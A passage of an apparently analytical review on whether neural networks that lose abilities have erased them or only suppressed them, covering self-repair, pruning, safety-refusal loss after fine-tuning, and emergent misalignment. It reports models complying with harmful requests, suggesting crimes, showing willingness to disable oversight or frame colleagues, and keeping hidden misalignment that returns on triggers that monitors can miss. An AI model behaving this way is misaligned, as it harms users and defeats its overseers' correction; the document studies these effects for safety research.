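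Spare connections weaken this kind of recovery. In Stone and Jupp's analysis, relearning some associations is expected to reduce the error on the others by a fraction equal to the number of relearned associations divided by the number of weights. If a network with 100 weights relearns 90 associations, the error on the rest falls by 90%. With 1,000 weights, it falls by only 9%, because most of the random damage lies in directions that relearning does not affect.

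After deletion, however, a network needs spare connections to recover. Suppose that the second weight in the example is permanently deleted instead of randomly altered. The output for a is still correct, so practising it changes nothing. The network can't in general get both a and b right with one weight, because correcting its output for b would mean changing that weight, which would make its output for a wrong. Plaut's network could recover because enough connections survived to take over the function of the deleted ones.

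The cos²θ rule assumes that damage has no preferred direction, but unlearning computes its changes from the forget set, so the rule cannot predict how much a language model will recover. It does show that a network can recover items it was not retrained on, even after random damage has obscured the old weights.

Even training on a new task can improve a damaged network's performance on the old one for a while. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) repeated the experiment with 100 random pairs, but after the damage they trained the network on five pairs it had never seen. After one pass, performance on the original 100 had improved in 63% of 380 runs when earlier learning had caused the damage, and in 65% when random noise had. With damage from earlier learning, fewer than half of the runs still showed an improvement after the fifth pass, while with random noise most still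 did after 50.

Harvey and Stone explain the effect geometrically. The damaged weights lie on a sphere centred on the old weights. In a space with many dimensions, a straight path from there to an unrelated point will almost always pass through the inside of the sphere first, bringing the weights closer to their old values. The measured effect was weaker than this predicts, presumably because training does not follow a straight path. Hinton suggested to them that a simpler effect might also contribute. The new training may make the network's outputs less extreme, which lowers the average error without restoring any particular memory. A small early gain from unrelated training is therefore weak evidence about what a network has retained.

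### Compensation without retraining

Language models can recover from some damage instantly, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt. They then measured the preferred answer's *logit*, the raw score from which the model calculates a word's probability.

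Ablating the layer removed its support for the answer, but later layers made up for much of the loss. Another attention layer contributed more, and some feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. These changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest. The developers had not used dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so it is not obvious why the model would have learned to cope with missing parts.

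No weights changed during the experiment, so the compensation came entirely from the model's earlier training and fits the definition of recovery. The ablated layer's own contribution was still missing. Good performance after an ablation does not show that the ablated part was intact or that it had been unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If the score falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, though sometimes the model did better without the head.

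Some of this repair is a side effect of how a model scales its activations. Just before the output, the model divides them by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head tends to make the activations smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Rushing and Nanda tentatively attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect. They had first assumed that self-repair was intentional, and they warn that other apparent repairs may also be by-products of putting a model into a state it would never normally reach.

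More recent work disagrees about what the compensating parts do before the damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dormant backups. The researchers tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads contribute most to the answer, "Mary". Removing all three changed the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

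Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of its verdict. Instead of simply removing the signal from these neurons, they reduced it in steps. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict followed a straight line,

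E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the unaltered model and 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones. The component's contribution at λ = 0 is "own", and γ is the slope of the line.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal even in an undamaged model. When the signal weakens, the component opposes it less, and so seems to compensate for the damage. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found a reliable slope in 68, of which 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

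Their evidence is better suited to this dispute, because complete removal gives only two measurements, before and after, which can't distinguish a part that switches on at a threshold from one that responds gradually. Gong and colleagues do show that the compensating heads matter. When they removed the main three heads and held the compensating ones at their original outputs, performance dropped sharply. On either account, the compensation relies on connections that existed before the damage.

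Compensation may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sentence to test six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. They compared ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, compensated for slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, compensated for only about a quarter.

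One reason is that the smallest model's counterweights normally reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so the smallest model could regain more when they weakened. Gupta and colleagues used only one narrow task, though, and size is not the only influence. In a related test, their model with 6.9 billion weights recovered about a third of the loss, whereas McGrath and colleagues found roughly 70% recovery in a model of similar size when they ablated whole layers on factual prompts.

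### Retraining after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deleted much more of a model and then retrained it. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

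Before the pruning, the last of the model's six layers had the highest share of neurons responding strongly to place names, but after retraining the fourth layer did. The neurons that took over tended to have responded to related words already. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" too. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but caution that the relationship is loose.

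This is good evidence that a model can regain an ability by a different internal route, but weaker evidence that the ability itself survived. The experiment retrained the model on the task it had lost, without comparing it to a model that had never been trained on that task. The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so recovering most of the ability in two is not obviously faster than learning the task afresh. What survived may have been mainly DistilBERT's general knowledge of language, from which any short course of training could produce a name tagger.

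A control experiment with another small model, DistilGPT2, supports the same conclusion. Deleting a random half of its neurons reduced its F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the half most associated with place names reduced it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The randomly pruned model recovered more slowly, but after eight passes through the training data it scored 0.453, slightly higher than before pruning. Training on this data could evidently restore performance on this task whichever neurons were missing.

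### Brain damage and amnesia

People with brain injuries sometimes improve on things they have not practised. Plaut describes a patient, EE, whom Coltheart and Byng treated in the 1980s. EE had injured the left side of his brain in a fall and had trouble connecting written words to their meanings. He practised 12 of 24 words containing "ough", with pictures as reminders, such as a tree drawn on the word "bough". His score on the practised words rose from 4 to 12, and his score on the other 12 rose from 1 to 7.

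In a second study, EE practised half of the common words he had misread. His accuracy on the unpractised half rose from 44% to 85%. His scores had been stable before the therapy, so natural healing is unlikely to explain the gain. His improvement does not mean the fall left his brain intact.

Other patients improve only on the words they practise. Plaut suggests that the location of the damage explains the difference, as it did in the network. Patients should also improve on words they haven't practised if the damage is close to the representation of meaning, but not if it is close to the representation of spelling.

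The effect can also occur without injury. In an experiment that Stone and Jupp describe, people learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard and then partly forgot them. Relearning some of the positions improved their memory of the rest. Not every study has found such an effect in people.

Amnesia researchers have a similar dispute about removal and suppression. Some hold that an injury or drug destroys a memory or prevents the brain from storing it. Others hold that the memory remains but cannot be retrieved, and they point to animals that remember again after a reminder. But a reminder can also teach the animal something, so this evidence has the same weakness as evidence from retraining a model on its forget set.

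Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory under Retrograde Amnesia*, found a way to test mice without a reminder. They genetically marked the brain cells that were active while a mouse learned to associate a chamber with an electric shock, so that light could later switch those cells on. Soon after the learning, they gave some mice a drug that blocks protein production. These mice later showed much less fear in the chamber, but when the researchers activated the marked cells with light, the mice froze in fear.

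The link between the marked cells and fear must have survived, because the light did not teach the mice about the shock. But the light supplied part of the memory, since the marking had recorded which cells were active during learning. The drug had also caused a physical loss, as the marked cells lacked the strengthened synapses that Ryan and colleagues found in mice without amnesia, although many connections among the cells remained.

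## Recovery of refusal and other value-driven behaviour

Retraining a model on some dates cannot teach it an unrelated date, but any example of a refusal demonstrates the whole behaviour, so retraining could teach refusal anew rather than recover it. Comparison with a baseline model that never had the original training is therefore even more important for conduct than for facts, but most experiments on conduct lack such a baseline.

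### Losing and regaining refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two chat models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They tested each model as released and in two versions that they had trained further to refuse, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, none of which contained a harmful request or a refusal. The table shows, before and after this fine-tuning, how often each version complied with a standard set of harmful requests and its score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge.

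| Model | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 refusal examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusal examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 refusal examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusal examples | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

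A second collection of harmless examples had similar effects. Guo and colleagues tested whether a few of the 100 examples caused this by conflicting directly with the safety training. When they chose examples that conflicted with it as little as possible, the Llama versions still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

Their description of the loss in general ability as mild is fair for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, but not for Llama, which lost 14 to 16 points on a test where guessing scores 25%. Some of Llama's lost refusals may therefore result from broader damage to the model.

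The refusals came back with very little training. In both families, 10 safety examples returned harmful compliance to 0%. Fifty safety examples were enough when Guo and colleagues had used 5,000 harmless examples instead of 100.

They could also restore many refusals without training, by making the model begin its answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.85% in the Llama version with 256 refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the version with 10,000.

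### The routing account

Guo and colleagues explain both the loss and the recovery in terms of *routing*. They propose that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training then connects this representation to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs the connection near the output, so the model still represents the request as harmful, but the representation no longer determines its response.

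One of their measurements concerns how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For each harmful request i, they calculated g(i), which lists how much the log probability of a refusal changes with a small change in each weight of one block of the network. The *sharpness* of the block is its sensitivity in the most sensitive direction:

Sharpness = largest value, over all directions v, of the average of (g(i) · v)²,

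where v has length 1. If sharpness is high, a small shift of the weights in the wrong direction can change the probability of refusing a great deal.

Refusal depended on fewer directions than answering science questions did. In the released Llama, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Training the model to refuse lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

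Some of this pattern follows from the formula. When a model is almost certain to refuse, g(i) is close to zero, so sharpness tends to fall as training makes refusals certain and rise as they become less likely. The location of the change is more informative. Sharpness rose in the last layers but continued to fall in the middle ones, which suggests that the fine-tuning affected refusals mainly near the output.

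Guo and colleagues also used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to find which words that layer favours. They calculated

Refusal margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word.

In the version trained on 10,000 refusals, the margin became positive near the output. After the harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive and the model complied. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal had survived but a stronger signal had overridden it.

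Finally, they gave the intact and fine-tuned models the same harmful request. Just before the fine-tuned model wrote its first word, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the intact model. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin. Copying activations in the other direction made the intact model favour compliance.

### Whether the old refusals survived

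The 96.9% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the refusal came from the intact model. Guo and colleagues define the final-layer activations as the output of the last layer, which the model then only rescales and converts into scores for words. The patch therefore shows only that the fine-tuning hardly changed this last conversion.

Copying the intact model's activations from earlier layers had less effect. This fits the routing account better, since it suggests that the altered later layers no longer turned those activations into a refusal. The result is evidence of where the damage was, but the damaged connection could have been either blocked or erased.

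On the routing account, safety training adds a connection between a representation of harm and a way of refusing. If models acquire that representation in pretraining, finding it after the fine-tuning does not show that anything from the safety training survived. Ten examples might have repaired the old connection or built a new one between a representation and a way of refusing that both already existed.

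The fixed opening has the same problem, but an earlier study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), provides the missing comparison. It used the same set of harmful requests to test base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. The 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Gemma complied with 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, respectively. When the answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", compliance fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma. Even the least effective of the five openings tested reduced it to 16.4% and 14.1%.

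These base models had no safety training to recover. They continued with a refusal because a sentence that begins as a refusal in ordinary text usually continues as one. Guo and colleagues argue that an opening phrase contains no safety knowledge, so the drop in compliance must reflect representations that survived. That may be true, but those representations could all have come from pretraining. The drop from 85.7% to 34.85% is smaller than the drops in the base models, although the two studies used different models and judges.

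Guo and colleagues' two Llama versions came from the same released model, went through the same harmless fine-tuning and received the same kind of opening. The version trained on 10,000 refusal examples then complied with 2.12% of the requests, while the one trained on 256 complied with 34.85%. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. The longer safety training must have left something in the weights that the fine-tuning did not erase, though this may only be a habit of continuing to refuse after "I'm sorry".

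The 10 safety examples are harder to interpret. To calculate savings, we would need to know how many examples a never-aligned model needs to reach the same level of refusal. The savings would be 0.95 if it needed 200, 0.5 if it needed 20, and zero if it needed 10. Guo and colleagues did not include such a model. Their own safety training can't take its place, because the released models already refused more than 90% of the requests before it began. The figure of 256 doesn't help either, because it is the number of examples they used, and fewer might have been enough.

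There is some reason to expect a never-aligned model to learn to refuse quickly. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models differed from their base models mainly in the first few words of their answers. The aligned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes this concentration of differences in the opening words as a known property of current models. If safety training mostly teaches a model to start its answer differently when a request is harmful, ten examples might be enough the first time too.

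A model could also reach 0% harmful compliance by refusing everything, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often their repaired models refused harmless requests. They repeated the tests of general ability after recovery, and most scores hardly changed. But such tests normally compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so a model that would refuse the same questions in conversation could still do well.

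Results differ across sets of harmful requests on whether the harmless fine-tuning removed only the extra safety training or also some of the developers' own. On StrongReject, the released Llama resisted 44.8% of the requests, the version trained on 10,000 refusals resisted 90.5%, and that version resisted 47.0% after harmless fine-tuning. The return to almost the released model's rate suggests that only the extra training was undone. On the main set of requests, the fine-tuning raised compliance from 0% to 59.6%, far above the released model's 6.2%, which suggests that some of the developers' safety training was lost too.

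### Restoring refusal from a donor model

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, brought refusals back without any safety examples. They worked with publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. From the original chat model, they took the refusal direction, the one that directional ablation deletes, and edited the fine-tuned model's weights in one layer so that it would write more strongly along that direction. The edit changes the output h of a weight matrix to

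h′ = h + βr, with β = α · r · (Πh),

where r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength of the edit. Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active when the model handles harmful requests. For most harmless requests β should be small, so the edit should make little difference to them.

Chhabra and colleagues measured both compliance with harmful requests in each model's own field and refusals of 1,000 harmless instructions:

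| Fine-tuned model | Harmful compliance | Change in false refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

Adding a refusal direction to the activations, an older method tested for comparison, raised false refusals by 89 to 98 points. Those models refused nearly everything, so they would have looked successful in a test with only harmful requests.

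The original model acts as a donor here, but it supplies only one direction, the same for every request, which is less than the donor supplies in Guo and colleagues' patch. The formula multiplies a signal that the fine-tuned model produces itself, so β would be zero if that signal were zero. The recovery therefore shows that the fine-tuned models still responded differently to harmful requests and could still turn a strong enough signal into a refusal. The experiment does not show whether safety training created those abilities, because it did not apply the same edit to a model that was never aligned, which might also have started refusing.

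The original model's direction also worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In the medical version of Llama 2, an automated search for prompts that defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time. A simpler form of the edit cut this to 4% with the original model's direction, but only to 25% with the direction Chhabra and colleagues found in the fine-tuned model.

Their measurements do not fit well with the routing account. In the medical model, harmful and harmless requests had become harder to tell apart along every direction they tried, which suggests that the recognition of harm had itself weakened. The output of the layer they studied also fell by about a quarter along the refusal direction. Almost all of this drop came from changes in the layer's inputs, and so from earlier in the network, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, place the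 damage near the network's output.

Both accounts may be correct for the models tested. The medical Llama still refused all ordinary harmful requests in one test and failed mainly on medical requests and on prompts designed to defeat refusals, whereas Guo and colleagues' models had lost most of their refusals. Fine-tuning on a specialist subject may gradually weaken the signal, while a short burst of general fine-tuning may override it.

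### Emergent misalignment and its repair

Fine-tuning can damage much more than refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow harmful training to broadly harmful behaviour *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One model, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

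Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the change by fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o, which had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers to their 44 test questions were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned after 35 steps. Thirty-five steps of four examples make 140 examples, but Wang and colleagues give the number as 120 in one place, 200 in another and a few hundred in the abstract.

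Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why so little was needed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that had become more active in the misaligned models. The most influential one responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models less so. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that harmful fine-tuning makes a bad one more prominent.

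The harmful training may only have suppressed the model's good conduct, so that a little repair training was enough to bring it back. But a little training might also produce good conduct in a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues ran the repair experiment only on the ordinary GPT-4o. They also had a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, and repairing that model could have helped to settle the question. Before any harmful fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and showed no general malice. Harmful fine-tuning made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary model.

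The helpful-only model had no safety training, yet most of its answers to the test questions were acceptable. The repair may therefore have restored only the normal behaviour of any helpful assistant, which a model could learn from many kinds of text that show good behaviour.

The repair was also incomplete, despite the 0.1% figure. Every kind of misbehaviour in a wider set of tests became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject may reverse the harmful fine-tuning, whereas training on another subject mainly stops its effects from spreading.

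### Answer length and fast realignment

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked whether fast repair depends on superficial features of the training data. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. At first the results looked even better than Wang and colleagues'. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

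Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the realigned model could become misaligned again. Their abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappeared after this correction, but in the results they report, only the realigned model's resistance to renewed misalignment disappeared. They still describe the model in the matched-length runs as realigning soon after the safe training began.

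Length could matter because a longer answer contains more words to learn from, so 40 long examples amount to more training than 40 short ones. It could also change the model's style in a way that carries over into the next round. Either way, the number of examples is a poor measure of how much retraining a model has had. Rao and colleagues' main results come from one model and one subject, though they saw a similar trend with medical advice.

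Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, controlled for length and found that repair was still effective, although with far more than 40 examples. A Qwen model of the same size had learned from a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Epifano trained it for another 107 steps, using one of three sets of 1,712 examples whose answers contained roughly the same amount of text:

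| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Corrected answers to the questions that had taught the bad advice | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| General chat | 14.9% |

The figures are averages over three training runs. Correct answers to new questions worked as well as direct corrections, so the model did not have to unlearn the bad advice item by item. General chat removed about half of the misalignment even though it did not correct the medical advice. But those conversations show an assistant behaving well, so they may have taught some good conduct directly.

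Epifano also tried changing the original training data instead of repairing the model afterwards. Leaving out half of the bad advice barely helped, with 26.3% of answers still misaligned, but replacing that half with correct answers brought the figure down to 14.1%. Correct answers evidently do more than displace bad ones. This makes rapid repair harder to interpret, because a set of correct answers also teaches the model, rather than only prompting the old behaviour to return.

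### Repair with material that has nothing to do with values

A better test of recovery would use training data that could teach the model little about good conduct. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of one of four kinds: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or pairs of summaries from which the model had to pick the one it had written.

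The misconduct score is the average of four measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them tested whether the model was willing to disable oversight or frame a colleague. The original model scored 0.03 and the misaligned one 0.49. After any of the four kinds of further training, the misaligned model scored between 0.05 and 0.08.

In the summary task, the model practised only the answers "1" and "2", which contain nothing about honesty or colleagues. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the original conduct had survived the harmful training. It resembles the return of a forgotten date after practice on unrelated dates, and is the clearest sign of recovery in any of these experiments on conduct.

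This result is not quite conclusive, because further training on any narrow task might weaken whatever the model learned last, including a habit of giving malicious answers, leaving the mild behaviour of an ordinary text assistant. The result also varied between models. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, training on correct advice reversed the misalignment most effectively and training on the summary task least. In Seed-OSS, which has 36 billion weights, no kind of training reversed it as fully as correct advice did in Qwen.

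Tagade and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about what harmful training does. They asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each, and most gave a wide range of answers, many of which named the wrong developer or none. Most models' accuracy at recognising their own writing also fell to about chance. Tagade and colleagues infer that harmful training breaks up the character the developers had trained, rather than replacing it with a coherent bad one. On either view, good conduct could return quickly, because further training would only have to bring back a character the model had before.

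### Misalignment that survives its repair

Training can hide bad behaviour as well as good. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment, but they could still give malicious answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

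No training took place between the two tests, so the models cannot have relearned the misconduct. The repair had suppressed it in ordinary conversation but left it in the weights. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a model after further safety training.

The request for Python did not cause the misconduct by itself. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and harmless conversation mixed together in a single round. With the Python request, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up a fifth of the examples and 25.0% when it made up nine-tenths. Without the request, the rate stayed below 0.4% at both levels. Since the rate with the request depended on how much insecure code the model had seen, it reflects what the model had learned.

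The cue can be an everyday subject. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, four-fifths of which were harmless. The rest, all for fish or seafood, contained a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

The fast repairs reported by Wang and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, and Epifano don't rule this out, because their main measures used general questions. Epifano acknowledges this for the medical model and leaves open whether the repair removed the learned tendency or only suppressed it. Wang and colleagues did find a possible warning sign inside the network. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the model showed no misalignment on their test questions, but its toxic persona feature had already become noticeably more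 active.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a similar tool to find 20 features that controlled emergent misalignment in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They then trained the model on bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Milder penalties gave a better balance between misalignment and incoherence, and the model still learned to give the bad financial advice.

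Misalignment gradually appeared as the model made more passes through the training data, even under strong penalties. Until then, the penalty had prevented misalignment from developing, and the model was still training on harmful advice when it appeared. The model may have learned the misalignment at that point rather than recovered something suppressed, so this is not good evidence that misalignment survives a repair.

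Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one with the penalty, and misalignment still came back. It disappeared when they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answer. The cause therefore lay in that layer or before it, but outside the 20 penalised features. A new search of the same layer found other features that could also steer the model towards or away from misconduct, and when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised those as well, misalignment stayed lower. Someone monitoring only the original 20 features could have missed its return.

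## What recoverability does to the inference about values

The case for separating knowledge of values from conduct assumes that a model which stops doing something has lost the capacity to do it. Quick recovery casts doubt on that assumption. In full, the argument from dissociation runs as follows:

1. One intervention abolishes a model's value-driven behaviour and spares its value knowledge.
2. Another intervention abolishes the model's value knowledge and spares its value-driven behaviour.
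3. If an intervention abolishes a performance, the capacity behind it is absent.
4. If one capacity persists when another is absent, it does not depend on the other.
5. Therefore, value knowledge and value-driven behaviour are separable.

Nobody appears to have established both of the first two premises in a language model. Even if someone did, premise 3 could be false. Deeb and Roger's models, for example, stopped giving the right years for historical events, but their weights still held much of what they had learned about those years. Premise 4 is more plausible, but it applies only to capacities that are absent, so the conclusion does not follow without premise 3.

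### Knowledge that may still guide conduct

Suppose that after some intervention a model can no longer say whether stealing is wrong, but it still refuses to help a thief. If the intervention removed the knowledge that stealing is wrong, the refusals seem not to depend on it. But the knowledge may still produce the refusals if the intervention only kept the model from using it to answer questions about right and wrong.

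*Double Dissociation*, by Davies, describes a successful inference of the same form from memory research. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that every lasting memory first passes through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but could not form new lasting memories. KF, who had a severe head injury, did not fit it. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet his long-term learning was as good as that of healthy people. Psychologists concluded that there must be a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

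If KF's short-term store had worked normally and he had only been unable to report its contents, he would have done just as badly with the digits, but his lasting memories could have passed through the store as the old theory required. A model with suppressed value knowledge may be in this position.

Whether refusals can still draw on suppressed knowledge depends on where the block lies. If it lies in the last layers, the middle layers may still represent a request as theft, and as wrong, even though the model can't state that judgment. Refusals could then still draw on this representation. RMU replaces the representation in the middle layers with something close to noise. If a model treated with RMU still refused, the later layers would have to be using other information, even if a little retraining could restore the lost knowledge.

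This suggests a weaker version of premise 3, in which losing the performance means that the capacity is *not operating* in the altered model. That is true of some kinds of suppression but not of others, such as a block near the output. Both kinds of model might relearn quickly, so we can't tell which kind we have from the speed of recovery.

### Conduct that the model may only be unable to show

The other half of the argument depends on a model that helps with anything, however harmful, and can still explain what is wrong with it. Such a model appears to have knowledge without the corresponding values, but if the intervention acts only on the output, the mechanism that turned the recognition of harm into a refusal may still be running. In that case the model has both capacities, and the intervention prevents it from showing one of them.

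In Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models, a stronger signal seems to have overridden the refusal signal. Someone who believes that knowing what is wrong always creates some tendency to avoid it could accept this result, since the tendency was apparently still there.

A model that never had safety training is a better example of knowledge without good conduct, because it has no trained refusals that could be hidden. Qi and colleagues' base models complied with most harmful requests. Base models also seem to make moral distinctions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examined the base and instruction-tuned forms of seven models. In all 14, the researchers found attention heads that influenced moral answers. Copying such a head's output from one version of a sentence into another shifted the model's moral verdict.

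This evidence has its own weaknesses. Such heads might respond to any judgement about what is acceptable, or merely to certain words. To test this, the researchers used comparison sentences about non-moral norms. Five people rated how moral the sentences were on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.2 for the comparison sentences and 2.8 for the moral ones. Also, a base model only continues text, so its failure to refuse may show that it has not learned to be an assistant, rather than that it is an assistant without values.

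### Three conclusions of different strength

"Separable" can mean several things, and recoverability does not threaten them equally:

- **Decoupled outputs:** a model can show value knowledge without value-driven behaviour, and the reverse.
- **Different causes:** different parts of the network, or different processes in it, produce the two.
- **Independent existence:** a model could have either capacity without having the other at all.

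The conclusion that a model's outputs are decoupled follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. If a model calls theft wrong and then helps with it, what it says doesn't match what it does, whatever is in its weights. A questionnaire about ethics therefore can't establish how a model will behave.

To show that two capacities have different causes, the suppressed one must stop operating while the other continues, but it need not be gone from the weights. Of the three conclusions, only independent existence requires removal, and each capacity must be shown to survive the removal of the other.

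Davies points out that two components can operate independently but depend on each other during learning. A model might need to recognise harm to learn which requests to refuse, and afterwards refuse them without using that recognition. Removing its knowledge of harm would then leave the refusals intact, even though developers could not have trained them without it. So even with true removal, a successful double dissociation would show that a finished model can lose either capacity and keep the other, but not that training could produce either one alone.

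### The reply from temporary inactivation

A defender of the argument can point out that neuroscientists learn a great deal about the brain without destroying any of it. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews the techniques. An injection of muscimol, a drug that increases inhibition, can silence a small region for a few hours. A metal or plastic loop placed next to the brain's surface can cool a larger region until its activity drops. Whatever was stored in the tissue is presumably still there, and the animal recovers when the drug wears off or the tissue warms up. Researchers still draw conclusions about what the silenced region does.

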